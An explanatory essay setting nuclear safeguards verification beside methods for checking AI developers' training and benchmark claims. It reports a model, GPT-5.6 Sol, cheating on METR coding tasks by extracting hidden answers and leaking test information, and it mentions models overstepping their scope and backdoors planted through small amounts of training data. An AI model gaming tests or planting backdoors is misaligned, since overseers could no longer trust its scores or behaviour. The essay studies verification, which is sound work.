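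The samples had already contradicted the declaration without the pictures, which came from a third party that may have had its own interest in the outcome. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea refused access because the sites were military and because the request relied on third-party information. The agency offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. North Korea refused this too, so secrecy alone did not explain its refusal.

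On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and that the agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone to weapons. The board limited its findings to what the agency's inspectors could support, and did not say that North Korea had built a bomb. It put the burden of proof on the country that held the records and the sites.

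Physical evidence can also disappear. In May 1994 North Korea was unloading fuel from the reactor, and Blix warned that his inspectors had been unable to take samples properly. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported that the agency might soon be unable to verify whether plutonium had been diverted. A rod's plutonium content depends partly on where it sat in the reactor, so measuring the rods reveals much less about the reactor's past once workers have mixed them up.

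### How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's production

South Africa gave the inspectors much more help. It joined the treaty in 1991, after secretly building and dismantling six nuclear weapons. South Africa's initial report had to list the nuclear material it held, and the report did not mention the weapons.

The IAEA's team asked for the accounts and operating records of South Africa's pilot enrichment plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium for the country's bombs. Safeguards agreements require a country to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), there were too many to read, so the team made random consistency checks and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. The team compared the declared output with electricity use, the hours each stage had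 run, and registers of what went in and came out. It found that the records agreed with one another and with the declaration.

The team also tried to account for the uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount in the feed should equal the amount in the product plus the amount in the depleted leftovers, apart from losses. In an invented example, a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If the leftovers weigh 995 kilograms and contain 0.26% uranium-235, they hold 2.6 kilograms of it, and the product must contain the other 4.5. But if the true percentage in the leftovers could be between 0.22% and 0.30%, the product could contain between 4.1 and 4.9 kilograms. A small error in measuring the leftovers can therefore hide a substantial amount of bomb material.

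South Africa's records were weakest for its leftover depleted uranium. The plant's managers had measured the valuable product carefully, but they thought the depleted uranium was worth little and had no formal programme for checking its measurements. When the team's totals did not balance, the team reported the discrepancy, suggested poor measurement as a possible cause, and concluded that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

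On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. The inventory may well have been accurate all along, but it left out the most important fact about the material, its use. In 1992 the team had visited Vastrap, a site in the Kalahari desert, and found no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. The agency's later report describes two shafts at Vastrap, dug in the 1970s for underground tests and then abandoned. The 1992 finding could therefore be literally true and still mislead readers.

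Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, later said that the team would have had to raise the matter itself if South Africa had not confessed, because the country had made far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. He said this in an interview on a training site run by PNNL, an American government laboratory. It is a good inference from the quantities, but he described it with hindsight, and the 1992 report does not draw it.

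After the announcement, the team reviewed the plant's history. According to IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team examined many thousands of records and received technical reports on matters such as chemical losses peculiar to the plant. From these, it estimated how much the plant could have produced, and concluded that it was reasonable to consider the declared amount consistent with that estimate. The discrepancy in the uranium-235 shrank to a size that ordinary uncertainty could explain. The team also compared the bomb-makers' records of uranium received and returned with those of the corporation that supplied it, and matched numbers on surviving weapon parts to the logbooks.

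All these papers came from one government, so they were not independent evidence as the North Korean samples were. But engineers had written most of them over about fifteen years to run a plant, and a forger would have had to alter thousands of entries so that electricity, feed and output still agreed. The team also measured samples of the uranium. It could not check the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices in this way, because nobody had recorded how much went into the programme.

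South Africa finished destroying most of the secret weapons documents on 23 March, the day before the announcement. The inspectors then recommended destroying much of what was left, since drawings and parts could teach others to build a bomb. They advised keeping the archive records for only three months in case of further questions. This was sensible, but later reviewers would have to trust the inspectors' account of papers they could not see.

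In the IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister*, Blix explained that the agency had worded its findings to show the "difficulty, indeed impossibility, of giving categorical statements". It therefore reported finding "no indication" of remaining weapons components, which is weaker than saying there were none.

### Graphite as a record of output

Some reactors contain a physical record of their output, separate from the operator's written records. In a graphite-moderated reactor, blocks of graphite slow down the neutrons that keep the reaction going and turn some of the uranium in the fuel into plutonium. The neutrons also gradually change the impurities in the graphite, which usually stays in place for the life of the reactor even though the fuel is replaced.

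Gesh (2004), in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method*, describes how to use this. Boron is a convenient impurity. One of its isotopes, boron-10, absorbs neutrons readily, while boron-11 hardly does. If R₀ is the original ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 and R is the ratio in a sample today, then

R = R₀ · e^(−σΦ), so Φ = ln(R₀ / R) / σ

Here σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons, and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each unit of area. Analysts take samples from several parts of the reactor, calculate Φ for each, and use a model of the reactor to work out how much plutonium the same neutrons would have made. In heavily used reactors, too little boron-10 remains to measure, so analysts use another element, such as titanium. Gesh notes that the method doesn't require a detailed operating history, though one reduces the uncertainty.

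*Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*, a technical report on a reactor in Wales, shows how to guard such an estimate against bias. Its analysts worked without knowing the operator's declared figure, so they could not adjust their assumptions, even unconsciously, to match it. Mitchell and Duvall lacked this safeguard when they recalculated Peary's position at his request.

According to *Nuclear Archaeology* (2014), the method estimates a reactor's lifetime output with a standard error of less than 2% when analysts know the reactor well. A 2% error is less than a kilogram for a small reactor that has made 40 kilograms of plutonium, but 200 kilograms for a country that has made 10 tonnes. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Errors in separate reactors partly cancel if they are independent. With four equal reactors, a 2% error in each becomes a 1% error in the country's total, which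 is still 100 kilograms.

Inspectors can tell from a reactor's graphite how much plutonium it made, but not where the plutonium went, and they can't use this method on a reactor they don't know exists. An owner could destroy the evidence by dismantling the core and disposing of the blocks, although this would be hard to do unnoticed.

### Testing a warhead without seeing its design

If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, each will want proof that the other is not handing over dummies. But neither will let a foreign inspector measure a real warhead, because the measurements would reveal its design. Earlier proposals put the detector behind an information barrier, a device that hides the measurement and shows only a pass or a fail. Glaser, Barak and Goldston object in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such devices are complicated and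 hard to certify. The host must be sure the device doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure nobody has rigged it to show a pass.

Their alternative adapts the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, who introduced it in the 1980s. According to Popular Science's *How To Detect Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Their Secrets*, a true statement must convince the person checking it, and a false one must fail after enough attempts.

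Suppose a host wants to prove to an inspector that two closed cups hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. They agree beforehand that each of two buckets should end up with 100 marbles. Each cup holds 60, so the host secretly puts 40 in each bucket. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both hold 100, so the inspector learns that the cups matched but not that they held 60.

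If the second cup held only 50, the host could put 50 marbles in one bucket to make up the difference. But he would have to guess which bucket the inspector would choose for that cup, and he would guess wrong half the time. His chance of going undetected for five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Glaser and Goldston (2015) therefore put the inspector's confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

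For warheads, the cups are a reference item and a test item, and the buckets are two arrays of detectors in which passing neutrons leave tiny bubbles. The host secretly preloads each array with the "negative" of the reference item, with more bubbles where the item will block more neutrons. The inspector chooses at random which array goes with which item. A machine then fires neutrons through both items into the arrays. If the items match, the preloaded and new bubbles add up to about the same total in every detector, 5,000 in the simulations.

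The totals can't be exactly equal, because the number of neutrons that get through varies randomly. If the host gives the preloaded bubbles the same kind of random variation, every total scatters around 5,000 by about its square root, 71, whatever is inside the item, so the inspector can't learn anything about the item from the scatter either. The scatter also limits the test. The inspector couldn't tell a difference much smaller than 71 bubbles in one detector from random variation, and would have to look for a pattern across many detectors.

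The abstract of *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) reports calculations that could distinguish a valid item from one with material removed while revealing "zero information". This protects only an honest host, because an item that doesn't match leaves a visible pattern that may reveal something about it. Philippe and others later compared real objects in an experiment, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

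The test shows that two items are alike, so two identical dummies would pass every round. The inspector needs a separate reason to believe that the reference item is a warhead. He might pick it himself from a missile that the host had on alert and keep it under seal until the test.

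## Can a developer prove how an AI model was trained without handing over its logs?

With the zero-knowledge warhead test, a host can prove that two objects match without revealing the design of either. An AI developer is in a similar position when it states what data, computing power and methods it used to train a model. A customer who paid for the training may want to know that the developer did all of it and added nothing harmful to the data. A government may want to know that a training run stayed under a legal limit. The developer could satisfy both by handing over its weights, data and code, but those are what it most wants to keep secret.

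Testing the finished model doesn't show how it was trained. A developer can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a user enters a particular phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase will probably miss it. Whoever checks the developer's claim therefore needs evidence about the training itself.

### Re-running a few pieces of a long calculation

At each training step, a computer takes a batch of data, measures the loss (how badly the model predicts that data) and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In the simplest version,

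W_new = W_old − η · g

where W stands for the weights, g is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The new weights depend only on the old weights, the batch and the settings. Someone with a checkpoint can therefore start in the middle of a run, repeat a hundred steps and see whether she arrives at the next checkpoint. Nobody could do that with Peary's march.

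A training transcript contains what she needs: the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a procedure for checking one.

1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each, it saves a checkpoint at the start, a list of the batches used, and the weights at the end.
2. After each epoch (one pass through the data), it hashes that epoch's checkpoints into a tree, like the one behind a public log, and publishes the root. This commits it to the checkpoints.
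3. The two sides draw segments at random, using a number that did not exist when the developer published the root, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger.
4. The developer keeps the drawn segments and deletes the rest, so it never stores much more than one epoch of checkpoints.
5. The verifier re-runs the drawn segments and compares her final weights with the developer's.

A random sample of segments from a large set of records will probably miss a single false one. This matters more for an AI model than for most archives because, as *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out, a developer can plant a backdoor with only a few pieces of data.

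Sampling can also expose the developer's secrets. The verifier receives only a few segments, but each includes a full set of weights, and weights from late in the run are very close to those of the finished model.

### Early methods and what they missed

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed re-running segments of training to settle who owns a model, since a thief may have the final weights without the training steps that produced them. The verifier re-runs the largest changes in each epoch, because honest training tends to move in small steps and a forger's shortcuts should show up as larger changes. The verifier also tests whether the starting weights look random. Otherwise the thief could train the stolen model for a few more steps and claim that its weights were a lucky starting point.

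Researchers tested this on two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 small pictures. Even an honest re-run gave slightly different weights, so they measured the gap as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. For ResNet-20, the gap was about 0.001 after one step but about 0.96 after a whole run. A verifier who repeated the entire training would therefore end up with a model almost as far from the developer's as one trained independently. Instead, she has to check short segments and allow a small difference in each. Shorter segments require more checkpoints. Saving ten times per epoch instead of once makes each check a tenth as long but takes ten times the storage.

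Shavit (2023) acknowledges in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that later work showed forged records could pass the original checks. Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs, which is harder than settling ownership. A thief forges a transcript to avoid paying for training, so a forgery that costs as much as training is useless to him. But a developer hiding a forbidden run might be willing to pay for both the run and the forgery, and also has the true transcript to work from. Shavit set out what a secure method would have to achieve but left finding one to others.

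He proposed a way to keep the files secret. The two sides set up a small cluster of chips that both trust, with no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of its transcript. Later it loads the real files into the cluster, which re-runs the segments and reports whether they passed. The verifier never sees the weights, but both sides have to be sure that the cluster is secure: she needs to know that nobody has rigged it, and the developer that it doesn't leak. Glaser and his colleagues raised the same objection to information barriers for warheads.

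In the same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, offered cheaper tests to run before any re-running. One relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. They define

memorisation = average loss on text the model never saw − loss on the text in question

A model's measured memorisation of a text peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, then fades. If the training transcript is accurate, memorisation of the seventh segment of data should be strongest at the seventh checkpoint. A fabricated checkpoint, such as an average of two others, doesn't show this pattern.

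To fix the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data, the developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes to a random number, and hashes the result. The final hash determines both. If the developer later changes one character anywhere in the dataset, the whole order changes, so it can't easily find an innocent dataset that would lead to the same finished model.

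Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tampered with the training transcripts. When they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the model's memory of earlier data stopped at the join. They could also consistently tell segments that used all the declared data from segments that left out even a small part of it. Additions were harder to detect. When they added a little undeclared computer code to one segment, the memorisation test missed it, because a verifier can't test for text she doesn't know about. But the weights had changed suspiciously far in that segment, and re-running it exposed the addition. A modest addition to a few segments would have escaped detection.

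The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The model produces this data during training, so the developer can't commit to its order beforehand. AI companies now use reinforcement learning heavily, so this is a serious gap.

### Why honest computers disagree

A forger can hide small changes within whatever difference the verifier allows, so researchers have tried to remove that difference, which comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and the discrepancies grow over thousands of steps.

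*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the developer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each layer of the network. Two chips then nearly always round to the same number. When a result falls close to halfway between two rounded values, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice when repeating the training. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 such corrections per step. Across every pairing of three types of Nvidia chip, the auditor ended with exactly the same weights as the developer.

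Once honest training runs match exactly, the developer and the auditor can compare hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they compare the halfway checkpoints, then the quarter or three-quarter ones, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, about ten comparisons identify the segment where the runs diverged, and a judge has to re-run only that segment. But the auditor must first repeat the entire training run, and Srivastava and colleagues concede that the developer must be willing to show the auditor its weights.

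*Verde* (2025) narrows the dispute further, to one operation within one step. Its software makes every chip add in the same order, so nobody needs a log of rounding choices. Gensyn, a company that builds tools for decentralised AI, used this approach to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters. It released the model in September 2026 with the full pretraining data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer with an Nvidia or Apple chip, and should get exactly the published result.

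Replaying the whole run on one machine would take far too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. They write that the run produces one hash that "definitively proves" how the model was trained, but it does so only after honest people have collectively re-run every step. OPEN-1B is the best demonstration so far that outsiders can check a training run, but Gensyn achieved this by giving up all secrecy.

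The other objection to exact replay has been speed. In June, *OVIG* (2026) still described it as hard to use in training software tuned for speed. In November, *CertiSum* (2026) reported identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips using a four-bit number format, often at higher speed than training in the common 16-bit format. If this holds for large runs, developers will find it harder to refuse exact replay on the grounds that it slows training.

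*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses how much a company must store when it fine-tunes its private model for customers (trains the finished model further on new data). For a model with 80 layers that trains for 10,000 steps, recording every layer at every step would take 800,000 entries. If the company groups the layers in tens and the steps in hundreds, it has 800 blocks and records only what passes between them. A verifier can recompute any block and check that it fits the neighbouring ones.

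### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A developer could give a verifier a zero-knowledge proof, which she can check without seeing the files. The developer commits to its data and weights, then turns the training calculation into a long list of equations that all hold only if it did every step correctly. Software produces a short proof that they hold. The verifier doesn't need to sample, because a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. However, the proof only establishes that the developer used the dataset it committed to, so she needs a further proof about what the dataset contains.

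These proofs have been very slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues report that a 2023 system took 72 seconds to prove one pass of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, over about 262,000 records. They report that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 22 minutes to prove a single step on 16 images for a network of 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take 275 days, even if each step took no longer to prove for a model twelve times larger. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a faster system, zkDL, which takes tens of seconds for networks of 10 million parameters.

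Newer work has made progress by proving narrower claims. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Each training step takes about 17 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps take roughly two days. A laptop can check the final proof in a fifth of a second. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out training entirely. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, then proves its score on text the auditor chooses afterwards. They still consider it "prohibitively expensive" to prove the full training of a model built like today's chatbots.

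| Method | Largest model in the main tests | Cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50, about 23 million parameters | Re-running the chosen segments | Small differences in every honest re-run |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million | 1.3% of the training, plus any re-runs | No overall rate; misses small additions |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million | The auditor repeats the run, in 1.3 to 1.7 times the usual time | None between honest parties |
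| *Verde* | Llama-3.1-1B, about 1 billion | About 60% more time | None between honest parties, by design |
| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11, 10 million | 22 minutes per step, or about 15 according to Liang and colleagues | Negligible chance of accepting a false proof |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for one score, adding up the parts they timed | Negligible, but covers no training |

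### Runs that the developer never declared

All these methods verify a training run that the developer has declared. A company could publish an accurate transcript of one model's training while secretly training another, and re-running every step of the transcript would reveal nothing about the second model. Shavit concedes that published transcripts would not rule out undisclosed models. Inspectors had the same difficulty with North Korea's plutonium, and they made progress by measuring things that the country had not chosen to report. Large training runs also leave physical traces, because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

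In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip would save a snapshot of the weights in memory at random moments and store its hash. Inspectors would keep a directory of who owns each chip, visit a random sample of the chips, and ask their owners for training transcripts that explain each snapshot. An owner who couldn't produce one would come under suspicion.

Suppose a rule bans training runs that use more computing than PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, and a company with 100,000 chips secretly trains a model with twice that much. Only snapshots from the second half of the run would be incriminating. At full speed, that half would occupy about 990 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, so a randomly chosen chip would have about a 1% chance of having taken part. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% of those involved would save none in that time. Shavit calculates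 that inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips a year, or 245 a month, to have a 90% chance of catching the company within a month.

Larger training runs use more chips, so they are easier to catch. He estimated that finding any run well above 10²⁵ operations (about four times the compute used to train PaLM) among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 checks a year. That would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The number of checks rises in proportion to the number of chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts total production at 20.2 million.

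Nobody had built this design. Chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so he would have exempted some chips. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that owners let inspectors monitor.

#### Counting chips and finding buildings

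According to *How to Catch a GPU*, public information is enough to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Inspectors could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. By Shavit's figures, 10,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in under two weeks at full speed, though real runs are slower. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, but that nobody can completely rule out a hidden site of that size or one with the power of 10,000.

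Inspectors would therefore also look for data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes satellite and aerial surveillance, followed by visits to suspect sites. It also suggests that countries share electricity data, because a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. These data are less sensitive than most intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds infrared images and the IAEA's practice of checking a building against its plans, to rule out a hidden room of chips.

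A developer could spread one training run over many small sites to avoid building anything conspicuous. Both *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treat this as a serious problem. Verifiers therefore have good reason to track chips from the factory onwards as well as watch for large buildings.

#### What the declared chips are doing

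A developer could also hide a training run inside a known data centre. An inspector can begin by comparing the chip-hours available with those the developer accounts for, much as the IAEA's team balanced South Africa's uranium. In a hypothetical data centre, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the developer accounts for 6.5 million. It says the other 700,000 were idle time and repairs, which is plausible for a tenth of the total. But 700,000 chip-hours is about 29,000 chip-days, enough for a training run the size of PaLM's if the chips were H100s running at full speed. The inspector therefore needs a way to check whether the chips were really idle.

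The developer may also have relabelled training as other work. Training repeatedly changes a model's weights, while answering customers' questions uses a finished model, and chips draw power differently for the two tasks. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) presents 930 five-second recordings of a single Nvidia H200 chip's power draw, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training from the other uses with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The researchers then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. An improved detector, tested on each disguise without having been trained on it, caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four.

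Even with 97% accuracy, most of the detector's alarms can be false if hidden training is rare. Suppose it misses 3% of training recordings and wrongly flags 3% of the others, and only 1% of recordings come from hidden training. Of 10,000 recordings, it would correctly flag 97 and falsely flag 297, so about three in four alarms would be false. Inspectors could watch a suspicious chip for longer, but this helps only if the errors are not all caused by the same unusual program.

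An outside meter on the power cable records power use in a trace the developer can't edit. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses the chip's own activity readings, which are cheaper to collect because they need no new equipment. But *Workload Identification* warns that an operator can fake those readings or replay old ones, so they are no more trustworthy than the developer's other records.

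Nobody has yet shown that power measurements work for a whole site, where thousands of chips run different jobs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector designed for that setting, but tests it on power traces from a mathematical model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses real measurements, including some of training hidden among declared customer requests, but they again come from a single H200.

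Inspectors could also record what enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway on the network cables that would capture this traffic. If the developer had declared that a cluster was used for customer service, the verifier could later re-run some of the recorded requests and check whether the declared model gives the recorded answers. The gateway design is schematic and does not cover undeclared chips, so it depends on someone else having counted the chips correctly.

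A blunter option is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires constant traffic between chips, much more than using it to answer questions does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such a limit as promising, hard to fake and probably possible with existing technology, but with many drawbacks. In June 2025, it estimated that more effective ways of checking what chips are doing would take at least two years to develop.

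## How far can outsiders check an AI developer's reported test scores?

Customers choosing between AI models rarely know how developers trained them, so they rely mostly on test scores. Each test, called a benchmark, is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the results, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it completes.

Scores are easiest to check when the developer has published the model's weights, because anyone with enough hardware can repeat the test. Many developers instead keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Customers can still send such a model the same questions, but *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have no guarantee that the intended model answered. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran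 and colleagues, 2026) warns that a dishonest provider could save money by substituting a weaker one. If the developer hasn't released the model at all, an outsider can at best read its evaluation transcripts, and without those has to take the score on trust.

Outsiders have to take some scores on trust even after a model is released. In September 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and said it had built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. It reported that Astra did so in 0% of cases, and that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% when run without its production safeguards. Customers normally can't switch those safeguards off, and they can't repeat the test unless OpenAI gives them the tasks.

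Outsiders who repeat a test need to know how much the scores are likely to differ by chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. Its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. A re-run that scores five points below the published result is very weak evidence that the developer misreported it. A gap of 30 points is too large to attribute to chance, but often the cause is that the two testers set up the test differently.

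### How test software changes a score

A model needs software called a harness to take a test that involves more than answering questions. The harness gives the model each task, carries out its actions and controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next.

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort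 set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Memory therefore mattered much more here than reasoning effort.

OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one of the games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's own harness, which retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations. OpenAI has a point, since a test that switches off a model's memory will underestimate what the model can do for customers who leave it on. But a developer that picks its own harness has an incentive to pick one that raises its scores. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, while the adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do at its best.

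Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. A comparison that spread in September put Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. TNW admits making this mistake in its own coverage. Checking each score separately would not have revealed the problem, because both were accurate.

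OpenAI's announcement gives the same score, 99.9%, as ARC Prize, an outside organisation. The announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praising the model, so OpenAI was probably repeating ARC Prize's result. If so, the match shows that OpenAI copied the number correctly, and ARC Prize's test is the only evidence for the score.

### When the model cheats

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

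Sol cheated on the test tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

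| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because the time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. A tester typically fits a curve such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

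where p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Let k be 0.6, and suppose a model succeeds at 45% of 16-hour tasks if the tester counts cheating as failure. Then h is about 11 hours. If counting cheating as success raises that 45% to 80%, h becomes 161 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show how a new ruling on a few long tasks can multiply the result.

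An attempt in which a model steals the answer can be counted as a success, counted as a failure, or left out, and none of these rules is clearly right. Counting it as a success exaggerates the model's ability, because the model hasn't done the task. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving such attempts out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR says it doesn't consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

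METR could detect the cheating because it ran the tests itself and could see the model's raw reasoning. A developer that published only a final score could have reported "over 270 hours" without fabricating data, and outsiders would not have known about the cheating.

### Reporting only the best version

A developer can also improve its reported results by testing many versions of a model and publishing one score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. They found that it let a small group of preferred companies test several versions privately and submit only the final version's score. The researchers name Meta, Google and Amazon as key beneficiaries.

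In their simulations, testing just ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Elo scale, which chess players also use, a model that is D points ahead should win a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of its contests. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes against an opponent that would otherwise win half. Singh and colleagues also entered multiple versions in the real Arena, and report that a company can gain an advantage this way even when the versions are identical or only slightly different.

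When a developer tests identical versions of a model and reports the highest score, any gain is luck. If ten equally good models each get a score with a standard error of ten points, the highest will on average be about 15 points too high. Choosing among versions that really differ is easier to defend, because a company that tries ten and releases the best has given its customers a better model, or at least one that Arena voters prefer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may fit their models to the format and subjects that are popular on the site, so a high score there may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

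Private testing is sensible because a developer needs to find out which version works best before releasing one. The site could allow this and still remove most of the luck by rating the released model only on new votes, excluding those the company used to choose a version. It could also publish the number of versions each company tried, which wouldn't correct the score but would help readers judge how sceptical to be.

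### What transcripts add

A reviewer with the evaluation transcripts can see which harness the developer used, catch cheating, find questions the developer marked wrongly and recount the results under a different rule, none of which is possible with only a table of scores.

Publishing every transcript can make a test useless, because other developers may train on the questions and answers, deliberately or not. Transcripts from a test of dangerous knowledge could also teach readers how to make a weapon. A developer can avoid both problems by publishing a hash of each transcript and then letting a reviewer who has agreed to secrecy draw a random sample. But the developer could still invent the transcripts before hashing them.

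A reviewer could check that a transcript is genuine by giving the same questions to the same checkpoint, but two honest runs may produce different text. Rounding differences like those between training runs can change one token, and, as Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026), every later token then changes too. The reviewer can avoid this problem by feeding the recorded text back into the model and checking, at each position, whether the model could plausibly have chosen the next token. Song writes in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) that methods that re-run a model or compare its internal activity work well for a verifier who has the weights, the full text and the random seed. A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights, and often lacks some of the text because the provider may add hidden instructions.

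### Secret tests inside attested hardware

An auditor who wants to test a closed model with secret questions usually has to send them to the developer's own servers, where the developer could read them. The developer could avoid this by sending the auditor the model's weights, but it won't. Specialised chips offer a way to run the test while keeping the questions secret from the developer and the weights secret from the auditor.

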